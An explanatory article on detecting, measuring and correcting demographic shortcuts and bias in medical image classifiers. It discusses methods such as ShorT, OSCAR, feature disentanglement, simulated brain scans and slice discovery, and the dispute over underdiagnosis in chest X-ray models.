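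A model can encode an attribute strongly and give unfair results without clear evidence of a shortcut. One example is the acne classifier, from a system that recognises 26 skin conditions in photographs. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than other patients, and the network encoded age strongly enough to predict it with an error of 9.6 years, compared with 13.3 for guessing. The classifier missed acne more often in older patients, and its unfairness was 0.058 to 0.076, higher than in the deliberately biased X-ray experiment. But changing how strongly the network encoded age made no significant difference to fairness (ρ = −0.177, p = 0.075).

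Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. Other possible causes include acne looking different in older people, or the training data having too few examples of it. However, −0.177 is close to the −0.224 that they counted as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-ray data. With at most 125 networks in each experiment, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.2, so the results don't establish that the two classifiers differ. Changing g over the middle of g's range also had little effect on the acne networks' age encoding, which made a link harder to detect.

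ShorT tests a way of training rather than one finished classifier, because each value of g requires training new networks. It doesn't measure how much harm the shortcut does. All the networks diagnose the same test patients, so the p-values reflect variation between networks but don't account for the choice of patients.

### Skewed training sets for Alzheimer's disease

ShorT can't show where in an image the network finds the attribute. In their study of brain MRI scans, Achara and colleagues combined a test on unbalanced data with a comparison of image regions. Two of their biased datasets linked Alzheimer's disease to sex and one linked it to race, with the association reversed in the test data. For comparison, they also trained baseline networks with the groups in similar proportions in the training and test data.

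The networks trained on biased data had lower F1 scores than the baseline networks, and the drop was larger for Alzheimer's disease than for healthy brains. Accuracy generally rose for the combinations of group and diagnosis that were common in training and fell for the rare ones. If the biased data had only been less informative, accuracy should have fallen for both common and rare combinations, so the pattern is evidence of a shortcut.

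The drop was smaller for race, where the training data were less skewed. One of the two types of network, a SwinTransformer, did especially poorly on Black patients with Alzheimer's disease. It started from random weights, whereas the other type, a ResNet50, had been pretrained on other images. The researchers say the SwinTransformer may have had too few examples of these patients to learn from, which could explain its poor performance without a demographic shortcut.

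### Comparing where networks look

To find out which brain regions mattered, the researchers made heatmaps, which estimate how much each part of an image contributed to the output. They used an atlas to divide the brain into anatomical regions, ranked the regions by their average value in each scan, and averaged the ranks over all the people tested. They did this for the baseline network, the network trained on biased data, and a network trained to predict the attribute. They then calculated two differences for every region:

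B = rank in the biased network − rank in the baseline network

P = rank in the attribute network − rank in the baseline network

If the bias made a network rely more on regions that identify a person's sex, B and P should be correlated. The rank correlations were:

| Network | Sex, first dataset | Sex, second dataset | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| SwinTransformer | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

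All of these correlations except the 0.08 were significant in an ordinary test. But B and P both subtract the baseline ranks, so they correlate even when the networks are unrelated. If the three sets of ranks are independent and have the same variance, σ², the covariance of B and P is σ² and each has a variance of 2σ². Their expected correlation is therefore 0.5. It is also 0.5 if all three networks resemble one another equally. Compared with 0.5, 0.85 is high, the other three sex results are only slightly raised, and neither race result is evidence of a shortcut.

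Achara and colleagues ran a permutation test to account for the shared baseline. The first sex dataset passed the test for both types of network, and the second passed for neither. Race passed only for the SwinTransformer, and that result is hard to interpret because the correlation was just 0.08. The heatmaps therefore provide evidence of a sex shortcut in one dataset but little evidence of a race shortcut.

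### OSCAR

The later paper with the chest X-ray experiment introduced a method called OSCAR, which handles the baseline differently. It also compares three networks: the one under test, one trained on balanced data to make the same diagnosis, and one trained on the balanced data to predict the attribute. For each network, it ranks the image regions by importance and takes each region's median rank over the test images.

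OSCAR then calculates a *partial correlation*, which measures how similar the tested network is to the attribute network after accounting for what each shares with the balanced network. Write T, A and B for the ranks in the tested, attribute and balanced networks, and r for the ordinary correlation between two of them. The partial correlation is

(r_TA − r_TB × r_AB) / √[(1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²)]

Suppose r_TA is 0.8. If r_TB is 0.9 and r_AB is 0.85, the partial correlation is only 0.15, because all three networks rely on much the same regions. If r_TB is 0.5 and r_AB is 0.4, the partial correlation is 0.76, so the tested and attribute networks share something that the balanced network lacks.

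For the X-ray networks trained with 25 images in each rare cell, the partial correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 with ResNet50 and 0.76 to 0.80 with InceptionV3, depending on how the researchers divided the images. The partial correlation fell towards zero as they weakened the association, but the encoding of sex in ResNet50 did not. For Alzheimer's disease, the partial correlation was 0.89, and the training data included 174 healthy women and 140 men with the disease, but only four healthy men and two women with the disease.

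The researchers tested significance by shuffling the regions. This probably makes chance agreement look rarer than it is, because the heatmaps are smooth enlargements of coarser grids and neighbouring regions tend to have similar values.

OSCAR also depends on the balanced network. If that network uses sex, the calculation may count part of the shortcut as normal evidence of disease. Achara and colleagues therefore describe the network as an approximate reference and don't assume that it is free of shortcuts. A developer who has no diseased patients from one group can't train such a reference. A researcher running a missing-cell experiment already has a balanced classifier, so OSCAR requires only one more network, which predicts the attribute.

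### Testing the maps by intervening

A correlation between heatmaps doesn't prove that the highlighted regions cause the errors. As a stronger test, the researchers used OSCAR's maps to weaken features from regions associated with the attribute and strengthen those associated with the diagnosis. They also tried this with maps whose values they had moved to the wrong places. The table shows accuracy in the worst cell, including for networks that classified hair colour in the CelebA photographs:

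| Images and network | No change | OSCAR map | Scrambled maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ResNet50 | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| Faces, InceptionV3 | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| Chest X-rays, ResNet50 | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| Chest X-rays, InceptionV3 | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

The maps clearly identified useful regions in the face photographs, at least for ResNet50. They hardly helped in the X-rays, despite the high partial correlations. Signs of sex may be spread across much of a chest X-ray, partly because of the shadow of breast tissue, and fluid doesn't always appear in the same place. The researchers also chose the strength of the correction using test images from all four cells, which many developers wouldn't have.

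Correctly locating the part of an image that the network uses does not show what the network detects there. In *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI*, Avci, Achara and colleagues (2026) point out that demographic information in brain scans could come from anatomy, differences in contrast between scans, or both. A correction aimed at anatomy would not fix a problem caused by contrast.

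### Several patterns in one dataset

OSCAR produces one map for the whole dataset, which can hide a shortcut that appears in different places in different patients. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, August 2026) extends OSCAR to individual images. It calculates the partial correlation for each image and splits it into the contributions of separate regions, which gives a shortcut map. Swapping the roles of the balanced and attribute networks gives a second map, for the diagnosis. A standard technique, non-negative matrix factorisation, then approximates each pair of maps as a weighted mixture of eight recurring patterns.

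For the chest X-ray networks, each rare cell had 500 training images, which corresponds to an association strength of 0.8. The accuracy gap between the best and worst cells was 41 points for a ResNet50 and 37 for a transformer, compared with 12 and 10 after balanced training. The shortcut patterns were mostly around the breast shadow and below the lungs, while the diagnosis patterns were mostly in the lungs. The ten X-rays that best matched a pattern were all from women for some patterns and all from men for others, so a single average map would have mixed different cases.

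The researchers tested the patterns by covering an eighth of each X-ray. For the transformer, covering the regions in the shortcut patterns narrowed the gap by 7.3 points, whereas covering random regions widened it by 23.2. This is good evidence that the location mattered. For the ResNet50, covering the regions in the shortcut patterns narrowed the gap by 5.9 points, about as much as covering random regions did (5.7). Covering regions chosen using maps made for individual images narrowed the gap by 11.8 points for the ResNet50 but widened it by 3.2 for the transformer.

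They also changed the features inside the transformer, weakening shortcut regions and strengthening regions relevant to the diagnosis. One round narrowed the gap by 12.8 points. Five rounds, with the maps recalculated each time, narrowed it by 20.3 points and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.4. That left a gap of about 17 points, still larger than after balanced training.

A region on the maps counts towards a shortcut if the tested and attribute networks both rank it higher than expected or both rank it lower, so a bright area can be one that neither network relies on much. The method works best when the same anatomy appears in roughly the same place in every image. It also examines one known attribute at a time, so it can't discover a shortcut based on an attribute that nobody has recorded.

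### Does removing the attribute restore performance?

If a classifier fails because it uses sex, removing information about sex from its features should improve its results on patients with unusual combinations of sex and diagnosis. Müller and Berens tested this in their study of pleural effusion, where sex and diagnosis matched in 95% of the training images. Most of their networks reduced each X-ray to four numbers, two for predicting effusion (z₁) and two for predicting sex (z₂). They then trained the networks to keep the two pairs independent, an approach called *feature disentanglement*:

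quantity to minimise = average error on the two predictions + λ × dependence between z₁ and z₂

They tried three measures of dependence. *Distance correlation* compares the distances between patients in z₁ with those in z₂. *Mutual information* measures how much knowing one pair reduces uncertainty about the other. *Maximum mean discrepancy* compares the overall distributions of the two pairs. They also tested a rival network of the kind used in TARA, and rebalancing, which shows the rare combinations more often during training.

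The second column of the table shows how accurately a simple classifier could predict sex from the features used for effusion. Guessing would give 50%. The last two columns show the AUROC for effusion.

| Method | Sex predicted from disease features | No association in test data | Association reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85% | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Rival network | 69% | 0.83 | 0.64 |
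| Rival network and rebalancing | 61% | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Rebalancing | 67% | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Distance correlation | 76% | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 54% | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Mutual information | 52% | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 82% | 0.74 | 0.49 |

The mutual information method removed nearly all the information about sex and raised the AUROC on the reversed test set from 0.46 to 0.85, without any rebalancing. This is strong evidence that the ordinary classifier used sex.

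Rebalancing alone worked about as well on the X-rays as rebalancing with distance correlation, even though it left more information about sex in the features. Sex was almost as easy to predict after rebalancing (67%) as after training with a rival network (69%), but rebalancing had an AUROC of 0.84 on the reversed test set, compared with 0.64 for the rival network. Adding distance correlation to rebalancing reduced how well sex could be predicted from 67% to 54%, but raised the AUROC by only 0.01, well within the variation between training runs. Removing more of the information about sex therefore had no clear benefit on these X-rays, but it may help on other data. On retinal scans with an artificial noise pattern as the attribute, adding distance correlation to rebalancing raised the AUROC on the reversed test set from 0.90 to 0.98.

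Distance correlation by itself barely helped with the X-rays. One likely reason is that sex and effusion were strongly associated in the training data, so features that predicted both correctly could not be independent. The penalty therefore worked against accurate diagnosis, and rebalancing removed the conflict. This can't be the whole explanation, because mutual information worked on the same unbalanced data, although training took 52 minutes, compared with 14 for distance correlation.

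A more basic problem with maximum mean discrepancy is that it is zero whenever z₁ and z₂ have the same distribution, even if one is an exact copy of the other, so minimising it doesn't make them independent. Müller and Berens suggest instead that the method's weak results may come from its sensitivity to how the features are distributed.

The benchmark's training set included some images of every combination, so these results don't carry over directly to a training set that is missing a combination. Rebalancing such a set can't resolve the conflict between independence and accuracy.

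Achara and colleagues also tried a simpler form of removal, taking out only the direction in the features most closely linked to the attribute. This did not change how well their biased classifiers performed. But in the collapsed-lung experiment by Fel and colleagues, penalising the direction linked to chest drains closed most of the gap with balanced training. Information about sex may be spread over several directions, so a classifier may still use it even if removing one direction has no effect.

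### Losing evidence of the disease

Removing an attribute can also remove legitimate evidence. For example, Brown and colleagues note that hereditary hair loss usually follows a different pattern in women than in men. A classifier may need to recognise features related to sex to diagnose both patterns correctly.

In their own X-ray experiments, they trained networks on balanced data to detect partly collapsed lungs or abnormal X-rays. Removing age information lowered performance without making the networks fairer. There was little or no age shortcut left to remove, so the intervention probably damaged features that were useful for diagnosis.

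If removing information about the attribute doesn't help the patients from a missing cell, the classifier may not have used the attribute, or the removal may also have destroyed evidence of the disease. Researchers can estimate that damage by applying the same method to a classifier trained on the balanced set. Suppose the method lowers sensitivity in group 1 by 15 points in that classifier but doesn't change it in the one trained on the missing-cell set. In the second classifier, the removal may have corrected a shortcut that lowered sensitivity by about 15 points, but destroyed enough evidence of the disease to cancel the gain.

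## What the test says about a model trained on ordinary clinical data

In the missing-cell test, researchers train new classifiers on data they have altered to leave one cell empty. The result shows whether a certain type of network, trained in a certain way, tends to rely on the attribute under that condition. A hospital usually wants to know whether the classifier it already has relies on the attribute, but that classifier learned from different data, which may not have had an empty cell.

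### From altered data to ordinary data

Carrying the conclusion over to an existing classifier requires at least four further premises:

1. The attribute and the disease are associated in the existing classifier's training data, in the same direction as in the test.
2. That association is strong enough to change diagnoses.
3. The existing classifier has the same design, pretraining and training method as the test networks.
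4. The ordinary data contain no other cue that the network would use instead of the attribute.

Anyone with the training records can check the first premise by counting patients. In the CheXpert X-rays that Brown and colleagues used, 19.8% of Black patients and 11.5% of White patients had an enlarged heart, so race and enlarged heart were associated in these data.

The second premise is less certain. At these rates, the log-odds of disease are 0.64 higher for Black patients. An image that implies a 50% probability of disease for a White patient would imply about 66% for a Black patient. That difference can change the diagnosis in borderline cases but rarely in clear ones. In a missing-cell set, the optimal rule classifies everyone in one group as healthy, whatever the image shows. If the groups were the same size, the CheXpert rates would give a φ of only 0.11, compared with −0.58 in the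 retinal experiment.

Developers can satisfy the third premise by reusing their own code, but outsiders often can't. Details such as pretraining can change the result, as Alloula and colleagues found.

The fourth premise can fail even if the other three hold. Suppose researchers test for a sex shortcut in diagnosing collapsed lungs and match the patients on chest drains. A network trained on these data might rely on sex, even though one trained on ordinary data would have relied on the drains.

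If the test finds no shortcut, that result is somewhat easier to apply to an existing classifier trained on ordinary clinical data. Networks that don't use an easily recognised attribute when the training data lacks one combination of attribute and diagnosis are less likely to use it when the association is weaker. The existing classifier could still do worse on one group for another reason, such as harder images.

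### Brain scans with a known answer

Simulated images allow a cleaner check of the second premise because the researchers know exactly how the groups differ. In *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2023) used the SimBA tool to generate 2,002 three-dimensional brain scans. SimBA started each scan from the same average brain, changed the shape of the whole brain slightly to create a distinct "person", and changed one small region to determine whether that person had the "disease". It based the changes on the variation among 50 real scans.

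In some of the scans, SimBA also changed a second region, as the mark of an invented group. This group included 70% of the diseased people and 30% of the healthy ones, so φ was 0.4 and no cell was empty. The researchers also generated the same people without the mark, then trained the same network from the same starting weights on each version. Any extra gap between the groups in the marked scans must come from the mark. They tried one mark next to the disease region and one on the other side of the brain:

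| Scans | Sensitivity, marked group | Sensitivity, others | Specificity, marked group | Specificity, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mark | 85% | 86% | 85% | 84% |
| Mark near the disease | 94% | 74% | 73% | 92% |
| Mark far from the disease | 90% | 73% | 81% | 91% |

A moderate association was therefore enough to cause large gaps. The formula that predicted accuracy in the photoacoustic experiment also works well here. It predicts that a network with 85% accuracy without the mark, if it makes optimal use of the group, will get about 73% right in the two rare cells and 93% in the two common ones. The results for the nearby mark match this almost exactly. Overall accuracy rose from 84.8% to 87.7%, so the classifier that used the shortcut would have scored higher in ordinary testing.

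Researchers can also check repairs against a known answer. Giving more weight to the rare cells reduced the extra gaps to less than one percentage point. A second method, *unlearning*, trained the network until an added output could no longer predict the group better than chance. With the nearby mark, gaps of 12 points in sensitivity and 16 points in false alarms remained.

The features can't have lost all information about the group. After unlearning, the network classified about 73% of the marked group as diseased, compared with 33% of the others, so guessing the group from its diagnoses alone would be right about 70% of the time. A failed attempt to read an attribute from a network is therefore weak evidence that the attribute is gone. Unlearning also lowered accuracy from 85% to 79% on the unmarked scans, where there was nothing to remove.

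SimBA gives up realism for this control. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) points out that the simulated groups don't represent any real population and that an expert has to choose the regions. Signs of age or sex are usually spread across an image and mixed with differences in scanners and disease severity. In this experiment, the mark was confined to one region and was the only planted bias, and the researchers tested only one type of network. Later users can at least vary how visible the mark is, as *Exploring Entropy-based Active Learning for Fair Brain Segmentation* (2026) does by doubling the average strength of the change. Simulations of this kind show whether a method can find or repair a known shortcut, but not how often real classifiers have one.

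### Examining an existing classifier

An audit should start by counting the four cells of the classifier's real training data, but outsiders often can't do this. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a review covering a decade found that fewer than 30% of authorised devices disclosed the demographic make-up of their training data. Even those disclosures may not be enough, because readers can't tell from the share of women in the data how many of the women had the disease.

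The next step is to measure sensitivity and specificity in each group at the threshold the hospital uses, with confidence intervals. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* describes two ways that comparisons between groups can mislead. Patients with poor access to healthcare tend to be scanned later, when the disease is more advanced and easier to detect, so high sensitivity in that group can hide a problem. The usual measure of calibration error, which compares predicted probabilities with actual rates of disease, gets worse as the test group gets smaller, so a minority group can look badly calibrated just because it is small.

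Unequal errors don't reveal their cause, so the last step is to retrain the classifier without the association. Suppose the training data contain 10,000 patients, and the disease rate is 20% in group 0 and 5% in group 1. Weights can remove the association without discarding anyone:

| | Group 0, healthy | Group 0, diseased | Group 1, healthy | Group 1, diseased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual patients | 6,400 | 1,600 | 1,900 | 100 |
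| Expected with no association | 6,640 | 1,360 | 1,660 | 340 |
| Weight | 1.04 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 3.40 |

Each weight is the expected number divided by the actual number. The auditor should first retrain the classifier several times on the unweighted data and check that the copies make about the same errors in each cell as the existing classifier. If they don't, the comparison doesn't apply to the existing classifier.

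Suppose the copies do match. If the weights raise sensitivity in group 1 from 60% to 75%, and false alarms also rise in group 1 while alarms fall in group 0, the association probably caused part of the gap. If the weights change nothing, the cause more likely lies elsewhere, as it probably did in the acne classifier that Brown and colleagues tested. However, the weights only make the same 100 patients count for more, so the network may memorise them instead of learning how the disease looks in group 1.

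The auditor should compare each group's error rates before and after, as well as the gap between groups, because the gap can also shrink when the classifier gets worse.

### Missing group records

These steps all require a record of each patient's group. If there isn't one, or if nobody knows which characteristic matters, *slice discovery* can search for sets of similar patients on whom the classifier does badly. The method in *Slicing Through Bias* has four steps:

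1. Take the classifier's internal features for each test image.
2. Compress them to 128 numbers, using an extra layer trained on the diagnosis.
3. Sort the images into clusters with similar features, keeping diseased and healthy patients separate.
4. Rank the clusters by Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true answer (0 or 1).

People then try to work out how the best and worst clusters differ. For collapsed lungs, the clusters differed in how many patients had chest drains, so the researchers suspected that drains were a cause of the gap between men and women. In CheXpert, 23.0% of men without a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women. The AUROC differed significantly between the sexes on ordinary test patients, but not on a test set in which drains were equally common in both. Drains therefore seem to explain much of the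 gap.

For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the researchers found a possible new shortcut, the cables of heart monitors. Among patients without atelectasis, cables appeared in 95% of the X-rays the researchers checked from the worst cluster and 10% of those from the best. Among patients with atelectasis, they appeared in 50% from the worst cluster and 99% from the best. A classifier that treats cables as a sign of atelectasis would produce this pattern. But slice discovery depends on somebody noticing what the images in a cluster have in common, which is easier with cables than with a subtle difference in anatomy.

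*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPRA, a method for developers who have group records for only a few patients. Separate networks guess characteristics such as age band, sex and image quality from each image. CAPRA then uses the patients with records to correct the guesses' probabilities, so that a guess given a 70% probability is right about 70% of the time. An auditor can compare the classifier's errors across the guessed groups. On retinal photographs, most of the benefit came from having records for 2% to 5% of patients.

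The next table compares CAPRA's groups with the recorded ones, using the characteristic most closely linked to errors in each collection:

| Images | Agreement with records | Gap between recorded groups (points) | Gap between CAPRA's groups (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | 83% | 4.9 | 19.0 |
| Skin images | 82% | 33.4 | 10.8 |
| Chest X-rays | 71% | 6.3 | 22.5 |

The guessed groups agreed fairly well with the recorded ones, but the gaps between groups differed in size. As with the skin labels in the retinal experiment, random mistakes in the guesses would make a gap look smaller. With two equally large groups and 85% of the guesses correct in each, a true gap of 20 points would appear as 14. In two of the three collections, however, the gap was several times too large, perhaps because the images that were hard to assign to a group were also hard to diagnose. CAPRA can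 help identify which characteristics to investigate, but measuring the gap still requires records of patients' actual characteristics. Li and colleagues warn against treating the guesses as a substitute for them.

### Biased test labels

Even complete group records don't help much if the diagnoses in the test data are wrong more often in one group. A dispute over chest X-rays centred on this problem.

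Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained classifiers on three public collections totalling 707,626 images, both separately and combined. They measured how often a classifier chose the label "no finding" for a patient who had a disease. In MIMIC, this happened more often to women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, US public insurance for people on low incomes. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in CheXpert and in the combined data. In the NIH collection, the highest rates were among men and people over 80, but the oldest group had only 37 test images labelled "no finding".

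The groups whose disease was missed more often generally had fewer false alarms. As in the retinal experiment, this pattern makes it unlikely that the classifiers were simply less reliable for those groups. The researchers concluded that the classifiers systematically underdiagnosed underserved patients and could amplify existing bias in healthcare.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that the experiment could not establish this. The original researchers had split each collection at random, so if doctors had missed disease more often in one group, the test labels would contain the same kind of mistakes as the training labels.

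In an invented example, a group has 900 healthy and 100 diseased patients, but doctors missed the disease in 25 patients, so those 25 are labelled healthy. One classifier detects 80% of all diseased patients. Another detects 80% of those the doctors recognised and none of those they missed. Each wrongly flags 90 of the 900 healthy patients.

| Classifier | True sensitivity | Measured sensitivity | Measured false alarm rate |
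|---|---|---|---|
| Detects disease in all patients | 80% | 80% | 11.9% |
| Repeats the doctors' mistakes | 60% | 80% | 9.7% |

A classifier with the same skill would have a sensitivity of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10% in another group whose labels are correct. By comparison, the classifier that repeats the doctors' mistakes looks almost perfectly fair. The better classifier seems to raise too many false alarms in the underdiagnosed group, because 20 of its correct diagnoses count as errors.

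Bernhardt and colleagues also saw a contradiction in the original argument. If the test labels are mostly correct, the training labels are too, since they come from the same source, so the classifier can't have learned to underdiagnose from biased labels.

A model trained on ordinary clinical data could still have learned unequal error rates from correct labels if disease was more common in some groups than in others. Bernhardt and colleagues report that in CheXpert, 7% to 9% of women over 40 had the label "no finding", depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% of younger women. Training on such data encourages a classifier that can recognise age to choose "no finding" more readily for younger women. The reply treats such differences as correctable with rebalancing or different thresholds. But a young woman whose disease the classifier misses suffers the same harm as in the missing-cell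 test. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that rates of missed disease should be equal even if the disease is less common in one group.

The criticism by Bernhardt and colleagues weakens the claim about cause. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found unequal error rates, but their study's design can't separate the effect of biased labels from that of differences in how common disease is across groups. They acknowledged that their labels might be biased, and Bernhardt and colleagues did not claim that the classifiers were fair.

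Better test labels would help to settle such disputes. For "no finding" in CheXpert, the automatically extracted labels had an F1 score as low as 0.76 against radiologists' labels. Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, describe two collections with more careful test labels. In CheXpert, radiologists labelled 500 studies by hand, and in VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection, five experts agreed on the labels for 3,000 test images. These labels avoid the errors of automatic extraction but not the mistakes that radiologists tend to share, so labels based on confirmed outcomes would be better still. Small groups would remain a problem, since a group that makes up 5% of 500 studies has only 25 studies.

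Biased test labels are less of a problem when researchers compare a classifier trained on a balanced set with one trained on a missing-cell set, because they score both classifiers against the same labels. Errors in those labels can still distort the size of the measured difference.

### Corrections that fail at other hospitals

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the most extensive evidence on classifiers trained on ordinary data. It is the published version of the study that found gaps of up to 30% between age groups. The researchers trained 3,456 classifiers on MIMIC X-rays, covering four diagnostic tasks, four demographic attributes and six training methods. As mentioned earlier, classifiers that encoded age more strongly tended to have larger gaps between age groups. The same pattern appeared for race (a correlation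 of 0.71 in one task) and sex (0.59 in another).

For enlarged hearts, ordinary classifiers had a 20-point gap in missed disease between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Methods that focus training on the worst-off group, or that use a rival network to remove information about age, could close the gap with little loss of AUROC. This is further evidence that the ordinary classifiers used age as a shortcut, although such methods can also close gaps with other causes.

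The researchers then tested the classifiers on X-rays from five other collections. Classifiers with a high AUROC on MIMIC tended to have a high AUROC on the new images, but fairness on MIMIC did not reliably predict fairness on them. In 5 of 16 combinations of task and attribute, the classifiers that were fairer on MIMIC tended to be less fair on the new images. In another 3, the link between fairness on MIMIC and fairness on the new images was positive but weak.

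The reason is that moving to a new hospital can affect the groups unequally:

new gap = old gap + (change in group 1's error rate − change in group 0's error rate)

One classifier, trained on CheXpert, had miss rates for men and women that differed by 0.1 percentage points. On MIMIC, the miss rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which widened the gap to 3.2 points. Closing the gap at the first hospital does not prevent such a change. The cause needn't be demographic. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes a retinopathy classifier whose sensitivity fell from 87% in validation to between 60% and 80% in public clinics in northern India, partly because the clinics' cameras produced poorer images.

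Yang and colleagues also compared ways of choosing a classifier when developers have data from only one hospital. Across 42 combinations of new dataset, task and attribute, choosing the classifier that encoded the least demographic information led to smaller gaps on average than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the original hospital. This is possibly because a classifier with little information about a patient's group is less affected when the association between group and disease changes. But for "no finding", classifiers with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration.

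A hospital therefore needs to check each group's error rates on its own patients and keep checking them after it starts using the classifier. At the time of the study, the US Food and Drug Administration did not require developers to test such classifiers on data from outside hospitals.

### Large pretrained models

Many newer classifiers build on a large model that others have trained on a huge collection of images, sometimes paired with text. Demographic bias persists despite the size of these models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested one on five chest X-ray collections from several countries. The model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and its gaps between groups were larger than those of board-certified radiologists.

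Those gaps don't prove that the model uses demographic information. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* criticises earlier audits for not separating real clinical links between a characteristic and a disease from the effects of the model.

*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* comes closer to testing whether classifiers use demographic information. The researchers trained 200 small classifiers on the fixed features of three pretrained models. Erasing the demographic information that a linear classifier could read from those features reduced the differences between age groups in how often disease was missed. This suggests that at least some of the small classifiers had relied on information linked to age.

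Pretrained models are also harder to audit. A model that learned from images and written reports may never have had a fixed list of diagnoses, so its training data may not divide into four cells that an auditor can count. A hospital can run a missing-cell test on the small classifier it trains on top of the pretrained model, but the result won't show which associations the large model learned earlier.

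### Attributes with a real link to the disease

In ordinary data, unlike in a missing-cell set, the association between attribute and disease may be real. Jones and Glocker describe an image as having two parts, signs of the disease (Z) and signs of the patient's group (A). They call the data unbiased if the signs of the group add nothing to the signs of the disease:

P(diagnosis | Z, A) = P(diagnosis | Z)

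They use this definition to prove a limit on methods that remove demographic information. If removal takes out information that ordinary training would have used, A must have helped to predict the training labels. If removal doesn't reduce accuracy on later patients, A must not help to predict their diagnoses. Both can't be true if the later patients come from the same population as the training patients, so removal can improve accuracy only when the association between A and the diagnosis changes. This fits Yang and colleagues' results, in which a rival network gave the smallest average gaps on X-rays from other collections.

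Sex in breast cancer diagnosis is the best example of an attribute that can improve diagnosis. Yang and colleagues point out that sex directly causes differences in risk, so a classifier's reliance on it should match its true effect rather than be zero. Suppose that 10 in 100,000 men have breast cancer, and that a classifier applying the same standard of evidence to men as to women has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98% in men. Among 100,000 men, it would find eight of the ten cancers but wrongly flag about 2,000 healthy men. A stricter standard for men might find only four of the cancers but would wrongly flag only about 100 healthy men.

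The same numbers are also the best argument against using sex. Using it spares the 1,900 healthy men further tests but misses four more men with cancer, whose disease is rare among men. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful the tests and delayed diagnoses are, and on who gets scanned. If doctors mostly scan men who have already found a lump, cancer will be far more common among them than among men in general, and a standard based on all men would be much too strict.

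The case for using race is weaker. Yang and colleagues note that race may affect disease indirectly, for example through income, and that such effects can differ between places and change over time. A classifier that learns them at one hospital may be wrong at another. Jones and Glocker argue that the data alone can't determine which links a classifier should use, because the same data can fit opposite causal explanations. People have to decide which links are fair. The missing-cell test can only show that a training method tends to pick up an association, whether real or false.

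If sex should count toward the diagnosis, developers can account for it separately instead of letting the network infer it from the image. They can train the classifier on data in which sex and disease are not associated, then use the log-odds formula to adjust its output for the known rate of disease among the men or women who get the scan. Doctors could then see how much of the result came from the image and how much from the patient's sex, and a hospital with different patients could change the rate without retraining the network.
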